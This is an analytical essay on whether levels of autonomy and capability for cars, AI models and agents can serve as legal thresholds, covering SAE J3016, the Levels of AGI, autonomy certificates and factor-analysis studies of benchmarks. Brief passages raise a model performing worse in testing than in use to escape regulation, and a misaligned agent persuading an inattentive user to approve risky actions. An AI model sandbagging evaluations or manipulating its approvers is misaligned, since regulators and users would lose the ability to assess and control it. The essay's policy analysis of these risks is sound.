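# Do Levels of Autonomy and Capability Work as Thresholds for AI Regulation?

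## Level schemes and the three tests a threshold must pass

A level scheme sorts machines into numbered or named classes, by what they can do or by how far they act without a person in charge. Car engineers have had such schemes for more than a decade. AI researchers now have them for general-purpose models and for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), and AI companies have written their own for the dangerous abilities of their most advanced models. Once a class exists, legislatures and companies tend to base rules on it. The edge of the class then becomes a threshold, and crossing it triggers a legal duty or a promised safeguard.

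In German road law, a car's level of automation affects who bears the burden of proof when it causes damage. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 so that drivers could use Level 3 and Level 4 functions and turn away from the driving, according to *Revision of the Road Traffic Act Almost Paves the Way*, an account by the reinsurer Gen Re. If a Level 3 car causes damage, the burden of proof lies on the driver. If a Level 4 car does, the injured party has to show that the technical supervisor, the person responsible for overseeing the vehicle, was at fault, as *Liability Perspective for Users of Autonomous Vehicles in the EU* explains. Under other rules, a class can determine who must report to a regulator or what a company may sell.

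### The families of schemes

The best-known levels are those for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines six levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard known as J3016. The levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation) and depend on how the work of driving is divided between person and system, including which of them responds when the system fails.

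*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares AI systems with people. Its scale runs from matching an unskilled person (Level 1) to outperforming every human (Level 5), and it rates narrow and general systems separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for agents, named after the user's role. These range from an operator, who runs the work, to an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

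AI laboratories use capability tiers in their safety policies to tie dangerous abilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, introduced tiers called AI Safety Levels.

### Where the levels came from

Numbered levels go back to work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people operate these vehicles from a distance and how much of the job a computer can take over. They produced a ten-level scale of automation. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace a line from that scale through the driving levels to those of Morris and colleagues.

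The driving levels began as an aid to lawyers. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, BASt, set up a project group to find out how German law would treat cars that increasingly drove themselves. To define what the group was assessing, its report, *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation* (Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, 2012; English version 2013), set out five classes based on the tasks that remain with the driver: driver only, assisted, partial automation, high automation and full automation. The legally important line ran between partial and high automation. With partial automation, the driver still watches the road all the time, as the German Road Traffic Code required. With high and full automation, the driver does not have to, and BASt concluded that using such systems was incompatible with German law at the time.

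SAE International's committee largely adopted the German classes, added a sixth for a car without limits on where it can drive, and issued the first edition of J3016 in January 2014. A project group had built the German classes to answer a legal question, but SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of that first edition, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal".

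AI researchers then borrowed from vehicle automation. Morris and colleagues named the driving levels as their model, arguing that a standard set of levels had made discussion of policy and progress clearer. *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a 2024 workshop paper that the think tank Interface turned into a policy brief in 2025, draws on the rules for autonomous vehicles to propose an "autonomy scale" for deciding who is liable when an AI agent does harm. In October 2026, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* applied the driving levels to organisations' computer systems. It replaces the roads and weather a car can handle with the domain in which a policy is valid, and the car's move to a safe condition with a rollback to a stable state.

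Driving is one task with a short list of parts to hand over, so it is fairly clear what a step up the scale means. The analogy is weaker for AI agents, because one agent may do tasks as different as booking travel and rewriting a database, and each author has had to choose what the steps should measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such proposals, finds that some scales measure the agent's task performance, some the agent's role and some the user's role. A "Level 3 agent" on one scale may therefore not be Level 3 on another.

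The AI laboratories' tiers have a different origin. Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A biosafety level is a set of precautions matched to a hazard, whereas a driving level describes how the driver and the vehicle divide the work, and others must set the precautions. Biosafety levels are therefore a more natural model for a threshold, provided that somebody can identify the hazard.

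### What the numbers permit

In the early 1940s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four kinds, of which the first two matter most here. On a nominal scale the classes differ in kind and the numbers are only names, like the numbers on players' shirts. On an ordinal scale the classes have an order, but the gaps between them need not be equal. The usual example is mineral hardness, where diamond (10) scratches corundum (9), which scratches topaz (8), but the step from 9 to 10 is far larger than the step from 8 to 9. The other two kinds, interval and ratio scales, also have meaningful distances between values. The kind of scale limits which calculations are meaningful. In the table of Stevens's scheme that *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, an ordinal scale supports a median, but an ordinary average requires at least an interval scale.

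The same limits apply to legal drafting. A rule for "Level 3 systems" needs only a nominal scale, which names classes without ranking them, but a rule for "Level 3 and above" needs an ordinal scale, which ranks them. A rule that averages several level scores, or adds the same extra burden at every step, requires the steps to be equal. SAE International calls its levels nominal and warns against reading Level 4 as better than Level 2, so legislators who write "Level 3 or higher" must justify the "or higher" on other grounds.

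Statisticians have argued about Stevens's categories from the start. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that designers of statistical software were reviving the categories without answering the old criticisms. The analysis here doesn't require the full typology, only a check of what each rule assumes about the numbers in it.

A more radical objection is that autonomy has no degrees worth numbering. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of how legal frameworks treat AI agents, calls it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a "level" on a spectrum when agents are a break in the architecture. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system. The objection is much weaker against a scheme with distinct classes than against vague talk of degrees, because a break in kind is a convenient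 place to draw a line. The driving levels have such a break between Level 2, where the human does part of the driving, and Level 3, where the system does all of it while engaged.

### Capability and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do when its abilities are fully drawn out. Autonomy is how far it acts, in a given use, without a person directing, approving or watching it. The two often rise together, and Morris and colleagues write that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but does not determine which level people choose. A system can easily have one without the other, however. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs unsupervised in the background all day. This agent has high autonomy even though it can do very little. A far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

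Companies have long distinguished between what their staff can do and what they are allowed to do. An engineer may be able to do a job but still need approval before starting. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply this distinction to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. They give each system one grade for what it can do and another for what the company allows it to do. The capability grade sets a ceiling on the permission grade, and the choice below that ceiling depends on factors such as whether a mistake can be undone. A coding agent's change to stored source code can usually be reversed, while a command to a chemical plant cannot. They argue that schemes modelled on the driving levels often treat the two grades as one.

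The difference between capability and autonomy determines which systems a threshold covers and who can move a system across it. Capability depends largely on the model, but autonomy depends on how the model is used, and a customer may be able to change it with a setting. A rule about autonomy is therefore easy to escape by adding an approval button that people click without reading, while a rule about capability will burden some systems that nobody lets act alone. The two are also hard to measure separately, since most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as *Defining AI Agents* notes.

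### Order, risk and decidability

A level must pass three tests to serve as a threshold. The order test is whether a higher level includes everything the lower one has. Regulators assume it does whenever they write "and above", or examine a system for an advanced ability and take the simpler ones for granted. Some authors build this assumption into their definitions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) defines five levels of "agency", meaning how much an agent's tools let it do, and says that a higher level "typically incorporates the capabilities of all lower levels". The word "typically" allows for exceptions. Morris and colleagues expected general systems to have uneven abilities, and saw a danger in this because a model might acquire strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning.

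The risk test asks whether a higher level means more of the harm or duty that the law cares about. A scale can put systems in the right order and still fail this test. Morris and colleagues expect a system at their "Expert" level to bring more risk of job displacement than the levels below it but less risk of botched tasks, so the result depends on which risk the law addresses. Feng and colleagues give an example from safety policies that treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. A Level 5 agent earns the money alone, and a Level 4 agent fails alone but succeeds once its user clicks "approve", so the two pose about the same risk. Duties sometimes follow levels better than harms do. In the German study, the manufacturer's exposure to product liability grew once the driver no longer had to pay attention, because the driver was no longer the obvious person to blame.

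Decidability, the practical test, requires that someone other than the maker be able to determine the level and that the answer survive attempts to game it. J3016 makes this difficult because a feature's level depends on its maker's design intent. A Level 4 feature on a test car remains Level 4 while a safety driver supervises it, and a bystander would see no difference from Level 2. The AGI levels are hard to determine for a different reason. Morris and colleagues left open what share of tasks a system must pass to earn a level, and they rated their own example, the image generator DALL-E 2, "Expert" in principle but perhaps only "Competent" when used by ordinary people who could not write good prompts.

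Feng and colleagues proposed a procedure for outsiders. A third party would run the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it reached a fixed pass rate, it would count as Level 5. Otherwise, the examiner would allow more human help, from approvals to advice to closer collaboration, until the agent passed, and the amount of help would determine its level. A certificate would then state the highest level at which the agent may operate. The idea is sensible, but the result still depends partly on capability. An agent designed to run alone but built badly would receive a low level of autonomy. An agent that asked for help it didn't need while being tested might also receive a low level.

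A threshold doesn't have to pass every test perfectly, but it does need to rest on a fact that outsiders can check and that roughly corresponds to harm. A legal drinking age is a crude measure of maturity, and it works because a barman can read a birth date. Levels can also be simple to apply. Zheng and colleagues kept theirs to five partly so that lawyers and risk officers, as well as engineers, could apply them consistently.

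### Two systems and one line

A calculation shows why the order test matters. Suppose a law covers any AI system whose weighted average score on two abilities reaches 65. System A scores 90 on the first and 40 on the second, while System B scores 50 and 80. If the drafters weight the abilities equally, both systems average 65 and the law covers both. If they give the first ability more weight, the law covers only A, and if they give the second more weight, it covers only B.

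| Weight on first ability | Weight on second ability | System A | System B | Covered by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 65 | Both, exactly on the line |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 70 | 62 | A only |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 60 | 68 | B only |

Each system's ability scores are the same in every row, and only the weights change. If *w* is the weight on the first ability, A's average is 40 + 50*w* and B's is 80 − 30*w*. Both equal 65 when *w* is one half, and any small change in *w* from there puts one system under the law and exempts the other. The choice of weights therefore decides which system is regulated, and the makers of A and B will probably each want weights that exempt their own.

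The difficulty arises because neither system is ahead on both abilities. If A had scored 90 and 80 and B 50 and 40, A's average would lie between 80 and 90 whatever the weights, and B's would never exceed 50, so every choice of weights would put the same system under the law. How much the weights matter in practice depends on whether real AI abilities look more like this second case or the first, which is an empirical question.

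Drafters can avoid averages by setting a threshold for each ability. A law that requires a score of 65 on either ability covers both of the original systems, while one that requires 65 on both covers neither. Liu and colleagues combine averages with thresholds in their risk classification of AI agents. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and take the average, but a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier whatever its average. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 is therefore in the top tier, even though it averages only about 1.17. This override keeps eleven low scores from hiding one serious danger, but it also puts many agents in the top tier, because long-term memory is enough for a 3.

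The averaging rule is easy to game. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A's maker needs only to lower the system's score on the first ability from 90 to 81 to bring the average down to 64.6 and take the system outside the law. It would be enough for the model to perform slightly worse in testing than in use.

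## What the schemes say about themselves

The texts that introduced these schemes differ on what a level records, which affects how a maker could game it. Each text also contains warnings about what its levels cannot establish, and these are relevant to whether a legislature can use the levels.

### Sorting a driving feature

J3016 begins by defining the "dynamic driving task", which covers what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to other road users. SAE International excludes the choice of destination, route and departure time, so a navigation app automates none of the task, even if the driver follows all its directions.

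A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for. One example in the standard is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves those conditions. A person can perform it by taking over the driving or parking the car, while a system does so by bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop such as one on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

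Five questions about the feature then settle its level.

| Question | Answer that settles the level |
|---|---|
| Does the feature steer or control the speed on a sustained basis? | No: Level 0 |
| Does it do both at once? | No: Level 1 |
| Does it also watch the road and respond to whatever appears? | No: Level 2 |
| Does it also perform the fallback? | No: Level 3 |
| Does it work only within a limited operational design domain? | Yes: Level 4. No: Level 5 |

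Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is Level 1. A feature that also steers is Level 2 if the driver still has to watch the road. A feature that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams and hands control back to the driver when the traffic clears is Level 3. A robotaxi that serves a city centre and parks itself after a fault is Level 4. Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 however advanced it is, because it intervenes only briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

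The line between Levels 3 and 4 depends on whether the system is guaranteed to reach safety by itself. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when alerted, and SAE International expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, goes further in the SAE International interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Wendling argues that a car cannot sensibly hand an emergency to somebody who has stopped paying attention, so a Level 3 system has to deal with anything urgent before it hands over. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves where there is a hard shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 if they can't reach safety on a bridge that has no shoulder.

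Whether a car is Level 3 or Level 4 can also depend on how a remote operator helps it. Wendling describes a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The car is Level 3 if someone in the operations centre steers it round with a joystick, but Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car steers itself, even though a passer-by would see the same manoeuvre.

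### What a driving level does not establish

In section 8.2 of the 2021 edition of its standard, SAE International describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured" and says no complete set of tests could conclusively identify or verify one. The level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and poor performance does not automatically change it. A Level 5 feature that encounters one road it cannot handle is still Level 5. Somebody who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car remains, in the standard's terms, the "fallback-ready user".

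This makes sense because the level tells people what they have to do, and they need to know that before they set off. If every lapse lowered the level, a driver's role would change with each software fault. Wendling also expects commercial pressure to keep makers honest, because a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would risk serious liability and its competitors would probably call it out. But this pressure mainly discourages exaggeration. A maker that wants to avoid the duties attached to Level 3 can call its feature Level 2 and tell drivers to keep watching, and its rivals have much less reason to object.

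A level doesn't show that a feature is safe, either. Under section 8.1, J3016 is a convention that imposes no requirements. An engineer may say that a feature fails the definition of Level 4 because it occasionally relies on a remote person for the fallback, but may not conclude from this that the feature is "non-compliant" or "unsafe". Wendling likewise defends the levels as comprehensive and coherent while accepting that the committee could have drawn them differently. J3016 therefore contains no claim that its levels pass the risk test, and evidence that a higher level means more or less danger has to come from elsewhere.

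Section 8.4 also makes the levels mutually exclusive, and section 8.3 rules out fractions such as 2.5. Wendling rejects the label "Level 2-Plus", which some suppliers use for their more advanced driver support, because the person in the driver's seat either has to keep watching or doesn't. Each level describes a feature, and a single car may have several features at different levels. It might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. A legislature that writes about "Level 3 vehicles" has to decide whether it means cars that have such a feature or cars that are using one. SAE International recommends "ADS-equipped" for the first and "ADS-operated" for the second, where ADS stands for automated driving system.

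### An order in roles but not in difficulty

According to Section 8.3, the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", and their numbers do not rank features by technical sophistication or by the order in which they should reach the market. Yet the sorting questions clearly have an order, since most add a function to those already covered. When the committee compared its levels with the German ones, it listed "a step-wise progression through the levels" among its improvements.

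Both descriptions can be right, because the levels are ordinal as a measure of how much of the driving task the system takes over and nominal as a measure of anything else. A law about who has to watch the road can therefore apply to "Level 3 and above", since the person does not have to watch at those levels while the system is driving. The level number cannot be used in this way as a threshold for danger or technical sophistication.

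Even the order of functions comes partly from the definitions. SAE International notes that a system may be able to drive without being able to perform the fallback, or the reverse. Some Level 2 cars brake to a full stop if the driver no longer shows any sign of supervising. This resembles an emergency function of Level 3 cars, but it does not move a Level 2 car to a higher level.

A system with a higher SAE level can pose an easier technical problem than one with a lower level. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed courses have existed for decades, and SAE International classes them as Level 4. Barriers keep other traffic out and the route is fixed, so the shuttle meets few surprises and can usually deal with a fault by stopping. A Level 3 car on open roads has to cope with bad weather and other drivers, which SAE International considers a significantly harder technical problem. The shuttle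 gets the higher level because it never needs a person to take over, and its simple surroundings are largely what make that possible.

An SAE level combines two separate facts, the division of roles between driver and system and the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system is designed to drive in. SAE International describes the two as independent and acknowledges that it collapsed them into one scale for simplicity. An accurate description has to give both, as in "Level 4, at low speeds in designated urban centres". A rule for "Level 4 and above" that didn't mention conditions would cover the airport shuttle and miss the Level 3 car in the rain. Makers could also game the rule in either direction, since they can choose the domain for business reasons as well as technical ones. For example, a maker could reach Level 4 without improving the driving system by narrowing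 the domain until the fallback becomes easy.

### A vocabulary for lawmakers

Despite these disclaimers, SAE International wrote J3016 partly for lawmakers. One of its stated purposes is to answer "questions of scope" in drafting laws, policies and regulations. This limited purpose is consistent with section 8.1, because a legislature can borrow a definition to specify which machines a statute covers and then decide separately what their makers must do.

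Once a statute attaches a duty to Level 3, the definition of Level 3 determines who owes that duty. Under section 8.2 of SAE J3016, whether a feature meets the definition depends largely on the manufacturer's intentions. SAE International accepts no responsibility for such uses, and under its rules whoever applies a standard must judge whether it suits the purpose. A careful legislature could keep the vocabulary but change how levels are assigned, for instance by looking at what the manufacturer tells drivers and what the car does when nobody responds to an alert.

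SAE J3016 has moved towards describing people's duties. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how a common terminology for engineers expanded to include human roles.

 

In August 2023, SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) started a joint project to revise the taxonomy, and a new edition of J3016 followed on 20 September 2026. The six levels remain, but SAE International changed their short names. The new label for Level 3, formerly "conditional driving automation", describes a car that drives itself in set conditions and a person who has to take over after an alert or an obvious fault. The old series of partial, conditional, high and full automation sounded like rising amounts of one quantity, whereas the new labels describe what the person has to do.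 SAE International cautions that the labels are not the definitions and that the document "is not a safety standard". The system's design still determines a person's role, even if the person neglects that role.

### Comparing machines with people

The AGI levels measure how good a system is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Position*, the conference version of the paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), arranges systems in a grid. The rows give the level of performance, and the columns separate narrow systems, built for a defined set of tasks, from general ones.

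| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
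| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None in 2023 |

The ratings date from September 2023, and general models have improved greatly since. The cut-offs are more durable. For a single task, they form an ordinal scale, because a system at the 90th percentile outperforms one at the 50th.

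A system's level depends heavily on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues say a system should be compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would leave out people who cannot read it. But they rate DALL-E 2 "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw, and most people are not skilled illustrators. It might get a lower level if it were compared with professionals.

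To reach a level, a general system must meet that level's performance standard on "most" cognitive tasks, so how much a regulator can learn from the level depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the pass mark is 60. An Expert system could then fail 40 tasks, and a Competent system might manage all 40. If the pass mark were 90, the Expert system could fail at most ten tasks that the Competent system can do. Morris and colleagues expect the right pass mark to be very high but probably below 100 per cent.

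"Levels of AGI" does not supply a benchmark. It leaves open which tasks should count, whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory, and whether the people compared with the AI may use AI tools themselves. It calls for a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, including open-ended ones that may need human judgement. New tasks would make it harder to train a model for the test, but companies would find it difficult to plan around a legal threshold that moved with each addition.

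According to Morris and colleagues, an examiner can show that a system falls short of a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that it has reached the level requires the whole suite of tasks. If legal duties begin at that level, this favors the maker, because it is easier to prove the system exempt than covered.

One clear advantage for regulators is that Morris and colleagues rate a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has released it. A regulator could therefore act before a product reaches the public, which is impossible with a definition based on, say, how many workers a system has replaced.

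"Levels of AGI" puts autonomy on a separate scale of six levels. At Level 0 a person does everything. From Level 1 to Level 5, the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels. An AI consultant, which might summarise documents on request, becomes likely with an Expert narrow system or an Emerging general one, while a fully autonomous agent becomes likely only with Exceptional AGI. Lower levels will still be useful. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, driving lessons and tests will need cars that people can drive.

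These predictions concern when people could deploy such a system successfully. A careless company could still let a weak model run unsupervised, and that model may do more damage than a strong one whose every step a person checks. A legislature worried about unsupervised action therefore cannot use a capability threshold as a substitute for an autonomy threshold.

Morris and colleagues modelled their levels on the driving levels, which they treat as though they also measured ability. They expect a Level 5 self-driving car to count as Level 4 or 5 narrow AI, which would put it above at least 99 per cent of skilled adults. J3016 requires a Level 5 system to drive wherever a "typically skilled human driver" reasonably could, but not to drive better than skilled humans, so a system that drove everywhere with only average skill could qualify.

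OpenAI's scale mixes ability and autonomy. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five stages on the way to AGI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Reasoners are more able than chatbots, but agents differ from reasoners mainly in acting on the user's behalf. A mediocre model with control of a web browser could therefore be placed at the third stage, above a brilliant one confined to a chat window. The sequence is plausible as a forecast of products, but a regulator could not tell from the stage alone whether a system was more able or just had more freedom to act.

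### The user's role and the autonomy certificate

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is "designed to operate without user involvement". As in J3016, the level reflects the maker's decision, and the same model can appear at any of the five levels. They illustrate this with a single request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, made to an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents.

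At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does much of it while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the tasks with the agent, works in parallel with it, and can take over its part at any time. At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent does the work and asks for advice on what to read, and the user can request changes but may be unable to make them directly. At Level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs something like a password or a signature. At Level 5 the user is an observer and cannot redirect the agent.

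The levels are ordered by the user's involvement, which shrinks at each step. A Level 3 agent asks for advice and approval, while a Level 4 agent asks only for approval. Feng and colleagues consider Level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work and Level 4 to large numbers of minor decisions, so they do not treat a higher level as better. They see a case for Level 5 where users would only make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment that contains its mistakes.

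The same level number means different things in the two schemes. For Morris and colleagues, "consultant" is the AI's role at Level 2, while for Feng and colleagues it is the user's role at Level 3. The difference is more serious at the top level. Morris and colleagues describe a fully autonomous agent that can determine when to consult people, while the user of a Level 5 agent in the other scheme has no way to reply. A statute that referred to "Level 5 agents" without naming the scheme would leave unclear whether the agent could still consult people, which is the point that matters most for oversight.

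An autonomy certificate would have an outsider vouch for an agent's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe a digital document, stored with the agent and valid only for a given model, prompts, tools and environment. Developers and other agents could read it before dealing with the agent. The issuer might be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company. They cite Cloudflare, which offers certificates to websites that meet basic security requirements, as a commercial precedent.

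To obtain a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The idea comes from the safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular use. The issuer would run its own private evaluations, then grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate because either can change how an agent behaves. The developer would then need to reapply, though minor updates might get a quicker review.

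This removes the maker's sole control over the level, which is the main weakness of J3016 as a basis for law. Proving "no higher" is the difficult part, because tests can catch an agent acting without permission but can't show that it will always ask. Because the proposed evaluation depends partly on capability, a badly built agent that never asks permission could also receive a Level 2 certificate and mislead its users.

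An issuer would be able to assess controls outside the model more reliably. If separate software blocks every payment until a person approves it, an inspector can examine that software without predicting what the model will do. But the approval itself might mean little. Feng and colleagues warn that users may stop reading what they approve, and that a misaligned agent (one pursuing aims contrary to its user's) could gradually persuade an inattentive user to accept risky actions.

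### Profiles in place of a ladder

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each agent a profile across four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how far the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. They do not combine the four into a single number.

A profile can record differences between agents that a single ladder leaves out. For example, a trading program might move real money all day without supervision but do nothing else, while a chatbot might discuss almost anything but have no tools. The trading program is higher in autonomy and efficacy, and the chatbot is higher in generality. Neither is higher overall, but a single ladder would have to put one of them first. With profiles, one agent clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as high on all four dimensions and higher on at least one.

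A profile doesn't specify which combination of ratings should trigger a duty, so a legislature must either set a threshold on each dimension or list the combinations that concern it. That takes more work than writing "Level 3 and above", but it makes the choice visible in the statute instead of leaving it hidden in somebody's scale. Outsiders would also have to measure all four dimensions, and a company could contest each measurement.

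### Who does what, and how well

J3016 and the agent levels sort systems by who does what, while the performance levels of Morris and colleagues sort them by how capable they are. The two kinds of scheme need different evidence. A maker that sells a feature as Level 4 tells buyers they will not have to take over, and a legislature can hold the maker to that statement even if nobody could have verified it beforehand. The maker's power to assign the level matters less if the maker faces consequences when the feature doesn't perform as the level promised.

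A developer cannot establish that a model is "Expert" just by declaring it. Rating a model's ability requires a set of tasks, a comparison group, a pass mark and an examiner independent of the developer, and Morris and colleagues supply only the comparison group and the percentile cut-offs. Developers also have a reason to make a model underperform on a test. The division of roles between user and system is harder to hide, because it has to appear in the controls and instructions that every customer receives.

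Roles may often be enough for liability, since much depends on who was supposed to be paying attention, but not for a rule meant to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals. A model that can help someone make a weapon has that ability at Level 1 as well as Level 5, and the user who directs its every step may be the person the rule is meant to stop.

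## Statistical studies of whether AI abilities come in an order

The calculation with Systems A and B did not show whether real AI systems differ mainly in overall ability or whether each is ahead on different things. Statisticians can investigate this because companies and outside testers have run hundreds of models on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A rule based on a total score works only if models rank in much the same order on every benchmark. The order test is stricter because each level has to include the ones below it.

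### How factor analysis finds a general ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a general ability that every subject draws on. Factor analysis grew out of this work. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to language models, treating each model as a pupil and each task as an exam question. The analysis separates the variation in scores that tasks share from the variation specific to one task. The analogy is mathematical, so a shared factor need not correspond to a single mechanism inside the models.

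In the simplest version, an analyst restates each score as a distance from the average model on that benchmark. The restated score equals the model's general ability multiplied by the benchmark's "loading", plus a remainder specific to that benchmark. The loading is the correlation between the benchmark and general ability. Its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that general ability explains, so a loading of 0.9 means 81 per cent and a loading of 0.5 means 25 per cent. Most studies report the average of these squares over all the benchmarks as the share of variance explained.

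### How a cumulative scale differs

In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman described a stricter pattern, the perfect cumulative scale. Anyone who knows how many tasks on such a scale a system passed also knows which ones it passed. School arithmetic comes close, since pupils who can do long division can nearly always add.

Suppose testers give five systems four pass-or-fail tasks, arranged from easiest to hardest by how many systems pass them.

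| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Answers that break the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 1 |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 1 |
| D | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1 |
| E | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |

Systems A and E fit the expected order, and B, C and D would each fit it if one answer were different. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is one minus the share of answers that break the order, here 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. The customary minimum is 0.90, so these tasks do not form a cumulative scale. Even 0.85 is weaker evidence of an order than it seems, because guessing the more common result for each task would get 14 of the 20 answers right.

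System B is the problem for a regulator, because an examiner who tested the tasks from easiest to hardest and stopped at the first failure would never learn that B can do the hardest one.

### Evidence for one main dimension

Studies of language models have repeatedly found one large factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed benchmark results for about a hundred public models. It used principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis but doesn't separate out the variation specific to each benchmark. Three components accounted for nearly all the differences between the models' scores, and the largest accounted for about four-fifths.

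Ilić and Gignac, also in 2024, analysed a much larger sample and named their main factor "artificial general ability". Its average loading was 0.81, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a review of such work. They also found a narrower factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. A model's number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) explained only a quarter of the variation in general ability, so a regulator could not infer a model's general ability from its size alone.

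Two 2026 studies use newer data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and found that every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on a single factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applied principal component analysis to a small set of tests covering general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

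| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto | About 100 | Standard public benchmarks | About 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The highest share comes from the smallest sample, so it deserves the least weight. The other studies agree reasonably well, given how much their models and methods differ. But the choice of benchmarks may account for part of the agreement. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* interprets its result as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, and offers a set of more basic cognitive tasks as an alternative. If developers keep writing tests of similar skills, an analysis of those tests will find one factor even if the models' other abilities vary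 widely.

The research institute Epoch AI has turned the general factor into a public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, although few models have been tested on all of them. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It estimates each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability, choosing the values that best fit the known results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses it to forecast progress and to look for sudden accelerations. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more able.

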